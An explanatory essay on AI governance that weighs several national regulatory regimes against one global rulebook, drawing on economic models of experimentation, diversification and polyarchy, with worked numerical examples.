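# Regulatory diversity as a hedge against a single mistaken AI rulebook

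## What is the claim, and what does the opposing view deny?

Regulatory diversity in artificial intelligence (AI) governance means that several jurisdictions apply different rules to the same activity at the same time. Governments regulate AI this way now. Tshilidzi Marwala's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 article for the United Nations University, describes the European Union as having a comprehensive AI law, the United States as taking a looser approach that favours innovation, and China as folding AI into its wider system of state oversight. A *regime* is all the rules, regulators and enforcement that one jurisdiction applies to AI. The alternative to regulatory diversity is a *single rulebook*, one set of binding AI rules that every jurisdiction applies.

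Some writers think the world is safer with several regimes for regulating AI than with one. Regulators who face a new technology will get some things wrong, and a single rulebook would apply those mistakes everywhere, while separate regimes would leave some countries free to do better. Their opponents reply that some AI failures would cross borders and be impossible to undo. A country's own careful rules are poor protection against such a failure if another country allows what causes it.

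A single rulebook can emerge without a treaty. *AI regulation*, a legal analysis of how states compete over technology rules, lists four possible outcomes: multiple local regimes, international harmonisation, one power imposing its rules on the rest, and a fragmented internet. Harmonisation and imposition can both produce a single rulebook, and imposition is already known as the Brussels effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes the two ways it works. Other governments may copy an EU law as a template, and companies that cannot cheaply build a separate product for Europe may follow the EU's rules everywhere. When the Council of the EU approved the AI Act in 2024, it said the law "can set a global standard".

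### The case for several rulebooks

Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, made the case for regulatory diversity in an August 2025 newspaper column, *The tradeoffs of AI regulation*, which his business school also published as *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation*. He thinks both Europe and America regulate badly, in opposite directions and for reasons that will persist. Europe steps in while an industry is small and has little influence, so the established firms it threatens dominate the debate and push the rules toward excessive caution. America waits until an industry is large enough to matter and has the money and lobbyists to shape the rules, and he gives crypto as an example.

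On Rajan's account, the world gains from the difference because American chatbots can first grow quickly under loose rules. When their makers want customers abroad, they face Europe's stricter standards, and by then they have the resources and the motive to find cheap ways to comply. Some of the resulting safety improvements then flow back to the United States.

He calls this the ideal scenario and expects something messier. He concedes that American companies could cause global harm before European regulators catch up, and that Europe may go on discouraging innovation before it starts. He still ends by suggesting that "perhaps the greatest danger" is that one side exports its rulebook and forces the other to fall in line. The column gives no argument for that ranking. This matters because the sequence assumes that the world can survive the early American mistakes and learn from them, which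 it might not be able to do if they cause the global harm he concedes is possible.

Bronwyn Howell (2024) reached a similar conclusion a year earlier with an argument about competition. *Competition in AI Regulation*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that when an industry is new, nobody knows which rules suit it, so governments have to experiment just as firms do with products. Competition between sets of rules then shows which serve society best. For Howell, the worst possible outcome would be rapid convergence on one global set of standards, which would put "all the AI regulatory eggs into a single basket" before anyone can see where the industry is heading. She suspects that the EU's AI Act may cause this convergence through the Brussels effect.

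Howell's evidence comes from broadband. The EU made network owners open their lines to competitors and treat all traffic alike, while the United States was less strict. Investment in next-generation fixed lines came later in Europe and was smaller. Howell gives no figures, and regulators might care about more than investment, so the example does not establish which side had the better rules. It does illustrate her reasoning, because without a second regime there would have been nothing to compare the European result with. She objects to convergence that comes too early, but allows that one set of rules may prove successful and become law as the industry matures.

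### Mistakes, and where the harm falls

Rajan and Howell both discuss regulators' mistakes, which can be of two kinds. A *wrongful permission* occurs when a regime allows something that causes grave harm. Rajan's example is the American market in securities built on subprime mortgages that preceded the financial crisis of 2008–09. A *wrongful ban* occurs when a regime forbids something that would have been safe and beneficial, as if a health ministry outlawed an AI tool for reading X-rays that would have found tumours radiologists miss. Both definitions depend on what the permitted or banned thing would actually do, which the regulator cannot know when it decides. A wrongful ban is especially hard to recognise because the benefit never appears.

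Where the harm falls matters as much as the direction of the mistake. *Contained harm* falls only or mainly where the mistaken rule applies. If a country allows unsafe self-driving cars, for example, the crashes happen on its own roads. *Spreading harm* reaches people under other regimes, whatever their own rules are. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) recalls that Meta's language model Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its debut. If a leaked model could help someone build a weapon, a strict law in the victim's country would not have stopped the leak.

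Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT had costs that stayed mostly at home. The country's data-protection authority blocked the system for four weeks that spring. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports the authority's reason, that there was no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train it. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all, over four months around the ban. The Italians' code output fell by 6.4% relative to the others, and their uptake of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. An earlier study discussed in *Beyond Code* looked only at the four days on either side of the ban's start and found no significant overall effect, so the size of the loss is open to dispute. These figures don't show that the ban was wrongful, since that depends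 on what the privacy protection was worth. They do show a cost that fell on Italy while French and Portuguese programmers carried on, and Italy was able to reverse the decision within a month.

Some mistakes cause an *irreversible failure*, after which nobody can restore the earlier state, so correcting the rule comes too late. Human extinction is the extreme example. The 2008 financial crisis spread to countries that had never permitted subprime lending, but it was reversible, and their economies recovered. A factory that permanently poisons one lake does irreversible damage that stays local. The dispute over AI regimes is sharpest about failures that are irreversible and also spread.

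Finally, having many regimes does not guarantee that they make different mistakes. A *shared error* is a mistake that several regimes make because they copied a rule or relied on the same source. Some current rules impose duties on an AI developer once the computation used to train a model passes a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers can now also make a model more capable by using more computation when it answers, so a training threshold may measure the wrong thing. If so, ten countries that had copied the same threshold would all miss the same models, however much their other laws differed.

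### The opposing view

Ian Bremmer, who heads the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, make the most direct case against a patchwork of rules. They contrast AI with climate change, where each country's effort helps because the climate responds to total emissions. With AI, they argue, a single "breakout" model could do untold damage, so global governance is "only as good as the worst-governed country, company, or technology", and there is little use in regulating AI in some countries if others leave it alone. Their shorter piece, *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), adds that waiting and correcting mistakes later will not work, because copying a model costs almost nothing, a released model can and will be everywhere, and "just one defection" could let a dangerous one escape.

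Suppose one country forbids an activity and another permits it, and the activity leads to a failure that spreads and that nobody can reverse. People in the first country end up where they would have been if their own government had permitted it too, except that they have also gone without whatever benefits the activity brought in the meantime. The outcome for everyone depends on the *weakest regime*, the one that permits most, or enforces least, among those where someone can carry out the activity.

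"Nothing" is a little too strong as a general rule. It holds if developers under the permissive regime would have gone ahead at the same pace anyway. But a ban in a country that hosts many developers at least removes their attempts and may buy time, and few countries host many. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Still, buying time falls short of safety, and developers can move. Marwala warns that a firm burdened by one country's safety audits may shift its work to a country with laxer rules, so that avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage. If he is right, regulatory diversity also gives firms a reason to seek out the gaps it leaves.

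The argument takes its most extreme form among those who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for an international halt, holds in the *Summary* of its draft agreement that if anyone, anywhere builds such a system with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that even if a brilliant scientist solved the problem of control, nothing would stop a different company or country from rushing ahead without the solution. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders, accepts that the signatories might have to use military force against a state determined to proceed. Someone who doubts that superintelligence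 is near, or that it would be lethal, can reject all of this and still accept the two-country argument as applied to a smaller catastrophe.

The opponents do not claim that regulators can foresee where AI is going, and on the whole they do not ask for identical laws. Bremmer and Suleyman say that AI's progress is inherently unpredictable, that rules passed today may be irrelevant within months, and that it would be a mistake to confine regulators to inflexible regimes, all of which is consistent with Howell's view. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, states that coordination does not require the same regulation everywhere, only attention to the gaps that cross-border development and use create. Marwala thinks a single global regulator is unlikely. MIRI and Miotti want every state to forbid one activity, which would leave each free to write its own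 rules on hiring software or medical devices. This common prohibition is a *shared minimum*, a rule that all regimes must meet and that each may exceed.

The opponents' objection covers only failures that both spread and cannot be reversed. They deny that one regime's good judgement protects its own people from such failures, and that the world will have time to learn from the regime that got it wrong. Some overstate how many failures spread. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists among the reasons for preferring treaties to domestic law that AI-related harms "cannot be contained within jurisdictional boundaries". That is not true of every AI-related harm, since those caused by self-driving cars can be contained.

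### Different mistakes in mind

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides worry about different errors. Howell fears that regulators will ban something they should have allowed. If a global rulebook turns out badly, she writes, the new industry will be cut off, or too tightly constrained to innovate, for the foreseeable future. Bremmer, Suleyman and Miotti are more worried about regulators allowing something harmful, and would not see missing out on some useful products as a disaster. Rajan is unusual in naming both errors.

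If most countries wrongly ban a useful technology, one permissive regime is enough to keep it alive, because somebody can develop it there and other countries can adopt it once they see that it works. One permissive regime is also enough to expose everyone to a technology whose harms spread and can't be reversed. Each additional regime adds to both effects, so the same feature attracts Howell to diversity and alarms her opponents. They could agree on how the mechanism works and still disagree about diversity, because they differ on which mistake is more likely and how bad it would be. Those judgments will differ between a chatbot that gives poor legal advice and *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

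### Two arguments that resemble the claim

The case for regulatory diversity is separate from the case for less regulation, though people often confuse the two. A single lenient rulebook concentrates risk as much as a single strict one, and many who want light rules also want uniform ones. In June 2025 the US budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and its supporters, according to the Stimson Center's *AI Regulation*, objected to the patchwork of state policies itself. That December the International Center for Law & Economics, in *Executive Order to Establish Unified National AI Standard Secures U.S. Competitiveness* (2025), welcomed President Trump's order for a federal framework and warned that disparate state rules would bring "crippling frictions". These disputes are within one country, but the same logic applies between countries.

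One can favour regulatory diversity and also want more intervention. Crum sees the AI Act as one approach among others in what political scientists call experimentalist governance, where independent jurisdictions face a common problem under deep uncertainty, watch each other's results and copy selectively. He also thinks the uncertainty around AI calls for regulators everywhere to be more interventionist than they were with earlier digital technologies. Howell's essay combines support for diversity with a preference for less intervention. She calls it fortunate that the United States has chosen a less prescriptive approach, and she counts voluntary industry guidelines among the healthy competitors. A reader can accept her argument against relying on a single approach without sharing that preference, and if the argument is sound, it applies equally to a world in which everyone adopts the American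 approach.

The other related argument is that local rules fit local values. Mügge (2021), in *Cooperation à la carte is the way forward for EU AI regulation*, argues that the ethical trade-offs AI raises are too diverse and too important for a single international approach, so the EU should cooperate where it can and act independently where its ethical goals require it. This may well be right, but it does not depend on anyone being mistaken. Even if every regulator knew what each AI system would do, Europeans and Americans might still want different things. The argument about insurance against error depends instead on uncertainty about how to achieve a goal, and would apply even if all countries shared the same goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the loss of regulatory experimentation and the loss of flexibility to suit local cultural and institutional contexts as separate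 costs of international coordination.

The two arguments can even lead to opposite recommendations. Mügge prefers global standards wherever they match European goals. Someone who wants diversity as a hedge would be uneasy in that situation, because countries that share goals and adopt one standard to reach them can all be wrong about the standard.

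## How could several regimes insure against one regime's mistake?

Several regimes could protect the world against a regulator's mistake in three ways. They might confine the harm of a wrong rule to one jurisdiction, reveal by comparison which rule is wrong, or leave a working alternative for a country that has to change its rules. Defenders of regulatory diversity often conflate these, but they rest on different assumptions, and an irreversible failure affects each differently.

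### Keeping the harm in one place

If the harm from a bad rule stays within the regime that adopts it, having several regimes spreads risk as an investor's portfolio does. Suppose five regimes each govern a fifth of the world's people, and each has a 20% chance of adopting a rule that turns out badly. On average, a fifth of the world's people are harmed, the same as under a single rulebook with a 20% chance of error. But the chance that everyone is harmed at once falls from 20% with one rulebook to 0.032% (0.2⁵) with five regimes that err independently.

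The same effect appears in the variance, a measure of how widely outcomes scatter around their average. Let each of n equal regimes face a loss with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the losses of any two regimes: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average loss is then

σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

Counting pairs of regimes gives the variance of their average error. Five regimes make 25 ordered pairs, including each regime paired with itself. The five self-pairs each contribute the variance σ², the other twenty each contribute the covariance ρσ², and averaging divides the total by 25. When ρ is 0, the result is 0.20σ², so diversity removes 80% of the variance. When ρ is 0.8, the result is 0.84σ², so diversity removes only 16%. Adding more regimes then hardly helps, because the variance cannot fall below ρσ², which is 0.80σ² here,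 however many regimes there are.

The correlation would be 0.8, for example, if all five regimes took their rule from a common source in four cases out of five and decided independently in the fifth. The chance that all five are wrong would then be 0.16, not far below the 0.2 chance that a single rulebook is wrong.

Reducing variance without changing the expected loss helps only if one disaster that hits everyone is worse than several smaller ones that add up to the same harm. This is often plausible, since a country in trouble can get food, doctors and money from unaffected neighbours. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster's severity rises with the square of the share of the world harmed. A disaster everywhere would then be 25 times as bad as a disaster in one regime out of five.

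| Arrangement | Expected share harmed | Chance that all are wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rulebook | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Five regimes, ρ = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Five regimes, ρ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.00032 | 0.07 |

Someone who thinks five regional disasters are exactly as bad as one global disaster would see no benefit in containment and would have to defend regulatory diversity on other grounds.

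Real regimes also differ in size. For a rule about developing AI models, the relevant size is the share of development each regime governs. In 2024, 64.5% of notable models were American and 24.2% were Chinese. Even if the regimes' errors were completely unrelated, those shares would leave the variance at a little under half of σ², about the same as with two equal regimes.

There are also reasons to expect regimes' mistakes to be highly correlated. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) write that banks came to assess risks in nearly identical ways, partly because regulators promoted "best practice". In the stock market crash of 1987, they write, many institutional investors were following the same strategy of selling when prices fell, and a negligible shock became a 30% fall. They add that managers have a personal reason to do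 what their peers do, since nobody fires them for doing badly when their peers do too. A regulator who copies a respected foreign rule may be protected in the same way. Goodhart and Wagner also note that correlations tend to rise in a crisis, so a figure measured in quiet years would make a set of regimes look safer than it is.

Laws can differ considerably in their text and still share a flaw. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), policymakers in the EU, the United States and China all understand AI through analogies with older technologies, such as infrastructure and online platforms. If these analogies are misleading, all three could make the same mistake at the same time.

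### Finding out which rule is wrong

A regulator sees what happens under its own rule but has to guess what would have happened under another. A second regime with a different rule replaces some of that guesswork with evidence. Researchers could estimate how much Italy's ChatGPT ban hurt its programmers only because France and Portugal had no ban. Such evidence is most valuable when a ban is a mistake, because the benefits it blocks can still appear elsewhere.

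US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis gave this idea its best-known form in his 1932 dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. He compared a state that tries new policies to a laboratory, whose experiments could go ahead "without risk to the rest of the country". Legal scholars Wiseman and Owen cite a later version from 1954, in which Henry Hart praised American federalism for providing "forty-eight separate centers" of experimentation. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, note that the Supreme Court has used Brandeis's claim to defend state policies on matters as varied as medical marijuana and jury procedure.

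By writing "without risk," Brandeis assumed that the harm is contained. His sentence also leaves out that a state may prefer to let other states do the experimenting, or may run experiments that are of no use to anyone else. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, modeled both of these behaviors mathematically, and they intend the model to cover independent countries as well as states in a federation.

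Their basic model has two districts. Each chooses a policy, for instance how redistributive to make a health reform, and then decides whether to experiment with it at a cost k. An experiment succeeds with probability p, and success raises the policy's value by 1. Both districts then see the results, and each either keeps its own policy or adopts its neighbour's. The districts have somewhat different ideal policies, and each is worse off the further its final policy is from its ideal.

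In one of their examples, p = 1/3 and k = 1/4. A district on its own would experiment, because the expected gain of 0.33 exceeds the cost of 0.25. If its neighbour is already experimenting with the same policy, the district benefits from a second experiment only when its own succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which has a probability of 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22. The expected gain is now less than the cost, so the district waits and copies whatever works. But both districts could have used a success, so the second experiment would have gained them 0.44 together, which is more than it cost. With only one district experimenting, the pair learns less than it should.

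A district can discourage this free-riding by making its own policy less attractive to copy. A market-minded state might try a health reform even more market-based than its own voters want, so that its more redistributive neighbour has to run its own experiment. The efficient course would be for each district to move a little toward the other, so that a success in either was useful to both. Both would be better off if they agreed to try the policies they each like best, but neither can hold the other to the agreement.

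Near-identical districts can do worse than moderately different ones. Distance here is measured so that a policy one unit from a district's ideal cancels out the value of a success. With the values above, districts whose ideals are more than 0.5 units apart each try their preferred policy. Between 0.24 and 0.5, they choose policies farther apart than their ideals, and below 0.24 only one of them experiments. If the model carries over to AI, like-minded countries are the most likely to wait for each other to experiment.

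Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central government that lets districts experiment freely and then imposes one policy on all of them. Harmonising at that stage is wasteful in itself, since it can force a district to give up a policy that works. The benefit is that districts expecting to lose their freedom want their own policy to be chosen, which gives them an extra reason to experiment and often a reason to pick something moderate. The two economists compare this to a tournament in which the loser has to live with the winner's policy.

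In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander says that federal guidance is "exactly what's needed to unleash the full power of laboratory innovation". The paper's mathematics supports a narrower claim. With two districts, harmonising can be better only if an experiment is more likely to fail than to succeed. In its worked case, the districts must also want similar things, with ideals less than 0.35 apart for the values above. With n districts, leaving them alone is always better if n is at least 1/p, so with five regimes harmonising can be better only if each experiment has less than a 20% chance of success. Harmonising is also worse if districts can pay each other the right price for policies they copy. A large enough benefit from having the same rules would make harmonising better, and companies that sell AI in many countries would say that the benefit is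 large.

Even where the model favours harmonising, it comes after the experiments, which is close to what Howell wants. The model also gives a reason not to treat the harmonised rule as final. Callander and Harstad think policy stagnates once a central government takes it over, and they conjecture that the central government will return an issue to the states when conditions change. Their example is American welfare policy in the 1990s, when the federal government seemed to have run out of ideas. AI changes quickly, so a global rulebook would need reopening often, and there is no world government to do it.

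None of this helps much against an irreversible failure that spreads. In the model, a failed experiment harms only the district that ran it, and both districts survive to choose the better policy. Comparing policies helps only if some regimes survive and can try again. If a failure is irreversible but local, other countries can learn from it even though the victim cannot undo it. If it is irreversible and reaches everyone, comparison can help only when lesser failures give warning first. A country that lets AI systems run its power grid might have several short blackouts before a long one, and its neighbours could act on the short ones. A weapon that works the first time someone uses it gives no such warning. Years without an accident under a permissive rule can even be misleading, because the years before a rare disaster look just like evidence that the rule is safe.

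### Having something to switch to

A government that finds its AI rules are wrong and abandons them needs a better law, preferably one that courts have already interpreted, along with test methods and people who know how to use them. Under a single rulebook, it would have to develop all of this from scratch. If another regime has taken a different approach, the government can copy its statute, borrow its tests and hire some of its staff.

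Governments already copy one another's policies on a large scale. Callander and Harstad cite research in which successful policies spread among similar American states, and other research that attributes most of the late twentieth century's move toward market policies to countries learning from others like themselves. In their model, a district whose own experiment has failed adopts its neighbour's successful policy whenever the loss from poor fit is smaller than the value of the success. They also consider a district that can reproduce only part of its neighbour's success. If half the value is lost in copying, the district gains by switching only when the loss from poor fit is less than half the original value. A regulator could probably copy a list of forbidden uses with little loss, but would probably lose much of the value of a system that relies on experienced inspectors.

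Easy copying makes it more attractive to wait for others to experiment. The model implies that two districts whose ideals lie 0.3 apart, with the same p and k as before, do best when a copier captures about 84% of a success. With perfect copying, they would have to distort their policies to keep each other experimenting. Measures that make a foreign regime more useful as a backup can therefore reduce the number of experiments worth copying.

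The help a country needs from others also depends on which mistake it made. If it wrongly permitted a technology, it may only need to copy another country's ban, which takes little expertise to write, though enforcing it can take more. To reverse a wrongful ban, it needs people who have supervised the technology, and it can find them only where some government allowed it. If every country either bans the technology or allows it without supervision, there are no such people, however much the rules differ.

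A country whose rules have failed can adopt another country's rules to prevent the next failure, but this won't undo the damage already done. For example, a country that has permanently poisoned one lake can use its neighbour's rules to protect its remaining lakes. Switching rules doesn't help if the first failure destroyed everything they were meant to protect.

### When countries carry each other's risks

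Containment is the only form of insurance here that works without learning or a second attempt. If one country permanently poisons its lakes, its neighbours still have theirs, but this protection requires the harm to stay within that country. If a harm affects every country equally, the correlation between their losses is 1, even if their regulators decided independently. Setting ρ = 1 in the formula gives σ², the variance of a single regime.

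Financial economists have studied a similar problem in banking, where each bank can look safer while the system becomes more fragile. Tabner (2015), in *Diversification and Systemic Risk (Digest Summary)*, repeats a comparison to mountain climbers on one rope. Each is less likely to fall alone, but a bad enough slip can take the whole party. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011), in *Diversification disasters*, modelled financial firms that share risks in this way. They found that sharing can be best for each firm but bad for society, which would do best by giving up some sharing to lower the chance of a massive collapse. The amount of harm depends on the distribution of the losses.

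In a simplified example, five banks can each absorb a loss of £1 billion, and each has one large loan with an independent 10% chance of going bad in a given year, which would lose £2 billion. If the banks keep their own loans, each has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and all five fail together once in 100,000 years. If they share every loan equally, each bad loan costs each bank £0.4 billion. All five banks survive one or two bad loans, but three or more cost each bank at least £1.2 billion, and all five fail. Sharing therefore cuts each bank's annual chance of failing from 10% to about 0.9%, but makes a joint collapse more than 800 times as likely.

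If a bad loan instead loses £10 billion, a single one costs each bank £2 billion and all five fail. The chance that at least one loan goes bad is 41%, so sharing has made each individual bank less safe too.

The second case is a crude version of a *heavy-tailed* risk, one where extreme losses are common enough to dominate the total. In the stable distributions, a standard family for such risks, a lower index α means a heavier tail, and sharing backfires when α is below 1. Averaging n independent risks multiplies the typical size of the loss by n^(1/α − 1). For five risks, this factor is 0.45 when α is 2 (the ordinary bell curve), which matches the formula above because 0.45 is the square root of 0.20. The factor is 0.58 when α is 1.5, so sharing still helps. Sharing doesn't change the typical loss when α is 1, and it makes the loss five times as large when α is 0.5.

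Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, proves a similar but more general result, that diversification increases risk when tails are extremely heavy but still reduces it when they are moderately heavy. Ibragimov and Walden, in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, show that similar results hold for losses with an upper limit, provided the range of possible losses is wide enough relative to the number of risks. This matters for disasters because the extreme cases in the 2009 paper have an infinite average loss, whereas no disaster can kill more people than there are.

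AI regimes whose mistakes stay at home are like the banks that keep their own loans, and regimes whose mistakes cross borders are like the banks that share every loan. The second comparison is imperfect because the banks chose to share, and sharing made each loss smaller. A country exposed to a leaked model did not choose the exposure, and the harm it suffers does not necessarily shrink because other countries suffer it too. The finance research therefore supports separate regimes only if the effects of their mistakes are separate as well as their laws.

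Countries could keep their different AI rules and agree to help whichever of them makes a costly but contained mistake. They would then share the cost of the mistake without all being exposed to it. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, find that insurers may refuse to share catastrophic risks even when together they have enough capital to cover them, and that a central agency may be needed to bring them together.

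## What changes when one permission is enough to expose everyone?

When harm spreads across regimes, having more of them makes harm to everyone more likely. Take the earlier example of five independent regimes, each with a 20% chance of error. If an error by any one of them harms everybody, the probability of harm to everyone is 67%, compared with 20% under a single regime. But five regimes also give the world five chances to permit something useful, so whether diversity is worthwhile depends on how often regulators permit harmful things or forbid useful ones, and on how serious each mistake is.

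### One approval or all of them

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off by comparing two ways of deciding which projects go ahead. In a *polyarchy*, any one member can approve a project, much as an inventor whom one firm turns down can try another. In a *hierarchy*, every level has to approve it. Sah and Stiglitz were mainly comparing market economies with bureaucratic ones, but they thought the results also applied to the organisation of the state.

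Every member makes mistakes, and members tell each other only whether they approve. If each approves a project with probability p, a two-member polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and a two-level hierarchy with probability p². Suppose each member approves 70% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. The polyarchy then accepts 91% of the good projects and 19% of the bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 49% and 1%. Unless the members are infallible, the polyarchy always accepts more bad projects and the hierarchy always rejects more good ones.

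Both structures accept a project when the two members approve and reject it when neither does, so they differ only when the members disagree. The polyarchy is therefore better if the projects that split the members are worth having on average, which is true when

a·x₁·p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a)·x₂·p₂(1 − p₂).

Here a is the share of projects that are good, x₁ is the gain from a good project, x₂ is the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that a member approves a good project and a bad one, respectively. For AI, the corresponding question is whether it would be better for the world if an activity went ahead when one competent government permits it and another bans it.

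Sah and Stiglitz (1984) lean toward polyarchy in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the working paper behind their 1986 article of the same name, because they judge the conditions that favour it to be more plausible. Surprisingly, they find that extreme losses among the available projects make polyarchy look better. In that part of the model, the chance of approval falls steadily as a project's value falls, so members seldom disagree about the worst projects and it hardly matters who has the final say. They also assume in the working paper that one project does not significantly affect the value of another, but in their 1985 paper they acknowledge that such side effects can be important and may strengthen the case for hierarchy.

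### Five regimes and one dangerous activity

To apply this to AI, treat each regime as a member and each AI activity as a project, and assume somebody will carry out an activity wherever it is legal. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of real regulators' error rates. Suppose five regimes judge independently, and each wrongly permits a dangerous activity with probability q = 0.1 and wrongly bans a safe one with probability r = 0.3.

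A single rulebook with the same error rates would allow 10% of dangerous activities. Five regimes prevent a dangerous activity only if all five ban it. The probability of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 41% of dangerous activities go ahead somewhere. A central regulator would be less safe only if it wrongly allowed more than 41% of dangerous activities, over four times the error rate of each national regulator. However, the single rulebook would also block 30% of safe activities, while all five regimes would block the same safe activity only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵).

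To weigh these against each other, let s be the share of activities that are safe, B the benefit lost when every regime bans a safe activity, and C the cost of the catastrophe when a dangerous one goes ahead. With n regimes, diversity has the lower expected loss only while

C/B < [s/(1 − s)] × (r − rⁿ) / [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − q].

The numerator of the second fraction is the fall in wrongful bans, and the denominator is the rise in wrongful permissions. If 90% of activities are safe, the right-hand side is 9 × 0.2976/0.3095, or about 8.7. Diversity is then better than the single rulebook as long as the catastrophe is less than about 8.7 times as bad as losing the benefit. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh bad projects against good ones in the same way for organisations of any size.

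The table adds a third arrangement, in which an activity needs permission from all five regimes. Losses are per activity, in units of B.

| Who must permit | Dangerous activities that go ahead | Safe activities lost | Loss if C = 5B | Loss if C = 10B | Loss if C = 50B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five regimes | 41% | 0.24% | 0.21 | 0.41 | 2.05 |
| Single rulebook | 10% | 30% | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
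| All five regimes | 0.001% | 83% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates wrongful permissions but blocks five out of six safe activities. It beats the single rulebook only when the catastrophe is at least 48 times as bad as the lost benefit. An intermediate rule, such as a majority vote, would block fewer safe activities than unanimity but allow more wrongful permissions.

Each added regime prevents fewer wrongful bans than the last, while the danger it adds shrinks much more slowly. A second regime cuts wrongful bans from 30% to 9%, but a fifth cuts them only from 0.8% to 0.24%. The second adds 9 percentage points to the rate of wrongful permissions, and the fifth still adds 6.6. With these error rates, a second regime is worth adding if the catastrophe is less than 21 times as bad as the lost benefit, but a fifth is worth adding only if it is less than 0.8 times as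 bad. When C is ten times B, two regimes are the best number, with an expected loss of 0.27B. Someone persuaded by Howell's warning about putting every egg in one basket could therefore want a second regime without wanting a fifth.

These results assume that benefits spread as easily as harm. In the model, a safe activity counts as saved once one regime permits it, although people elsewhere may have to wait for their own governments to follow. If they get only half the benefit in the meantime, the break-even figure falls from 8.7 to 4.3. If they get none, five regimes save nothing on average and only add danger. But if only a tenth of the harm crosses borders, the figure rises to about 87. If none does, the average harm is the same under both arrangements, as in the earlier example. The answer therefore varies from one AI harm to another.

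The break-even figure also depends on how easily regulators can recognise the danger. If each regime wrongly permits only 1% of dangerous activities, it rises to about 69. This is the optimistic possibility in Sah and Stiglitz's model, where the worst projects are also the easiest to reject. That seems reasonable for an AI service that openly sells instructions for making nerve gas, but less so for a training method whose dangers appear only after someone has used it, because a regulator would have little evidence on which to reject it.

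An expected loss can also understate how much worse an irreversible failure is than an ordinary cost. Suppose regulators consider ten dangerous activities one after another, and permitting any one of them causes an irreversible failure that may leave nothing for later good decisions to protect. At the original error rates, the single rulebook has a 35% chance of blocking all ten, while the five regimes have a 0.5% chance.

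Sah and Stiglitz found that combining the two structures can reduce both kinds of error. If each of the five regimes requires two independent reviewers to approve an activity, each regime becomes stricter, but a developer still has five places to apply. Wrongful permissions fall to 4.9% and wrongful bans to 3.5%, both lower than under the original single rulebook. They show that with enough layers of this kind, screening becomes perfect, and the only obstacle is its cost. However, the improvement comes from having ten independent reviews, which a single authority could also commission. If it approved whatever at least four of the ten reviewers approved, its rate of wrongful permissions would be 1.3% and its rate of wrongful bans 1.1%.

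### When regimes make the same mistakes

Five regulators who judge independently are unlikely to all overlook the value of a safe tool and ban it. Their independence also makes it more likely that at least one will miss the danger in a harmful tool and permit it.

Suppose instead that the five regimes judge alike in 80% of cases and independently in the rest. Wrongful permissions then fall from 41% to about 16%, close to the single rulebook's 10%, while wrongful bans rise from 0.24% to about 24%, close to the single rulebook's 30%. The world is safer than with five independent regimes but has lost most of its protection against a mistaken ban. Evidence that today's AI laws share their errors therefore weakens both the case for diversity and the case against it.

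In this simple version, the break-even figure is still 8.7, because copying shrinks the benefit and the danger of diversity by the same proportion. The figure changes if regimes share one kind of error more than the other. It falls to 1.7 if they judge alike on 80% of safe activities but independently on dangerous ones, and rises to 43 if they judge alike on 80% of dangerous activities but independently on safe ones. The best combination is a common judgement about dangerous activities and separate judgements about everything else, which is roughly what supporters of a shared minimum want. But nobody can sort activities perfectly into those two groups in advance.

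Some evidence suggests that errors can be shared unequally in this way, although it comes from AI models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, added correlated errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model and tested it on 174,384 votes by 28 language models. The models had to accept or reject items such as factual claims and computer programs. Among openly available models from different families, the underlying judgements had an average correlation of about 0.6 for both good and bad items, but for some pairs of models the correlation differed considerably between good items and bad ones.

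Their mathematics applies to any group of judges. As the correlation between judges' errors approaches 1, every voting rule gives the same result as asking one judge. They also show that when errors on bad items are more correlated than errors on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that an item is good. If every government approves an AI system after reading the same safety evaluation, their agreement may show little more than that the evaluation was favourable.

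### The unilateralist's curse

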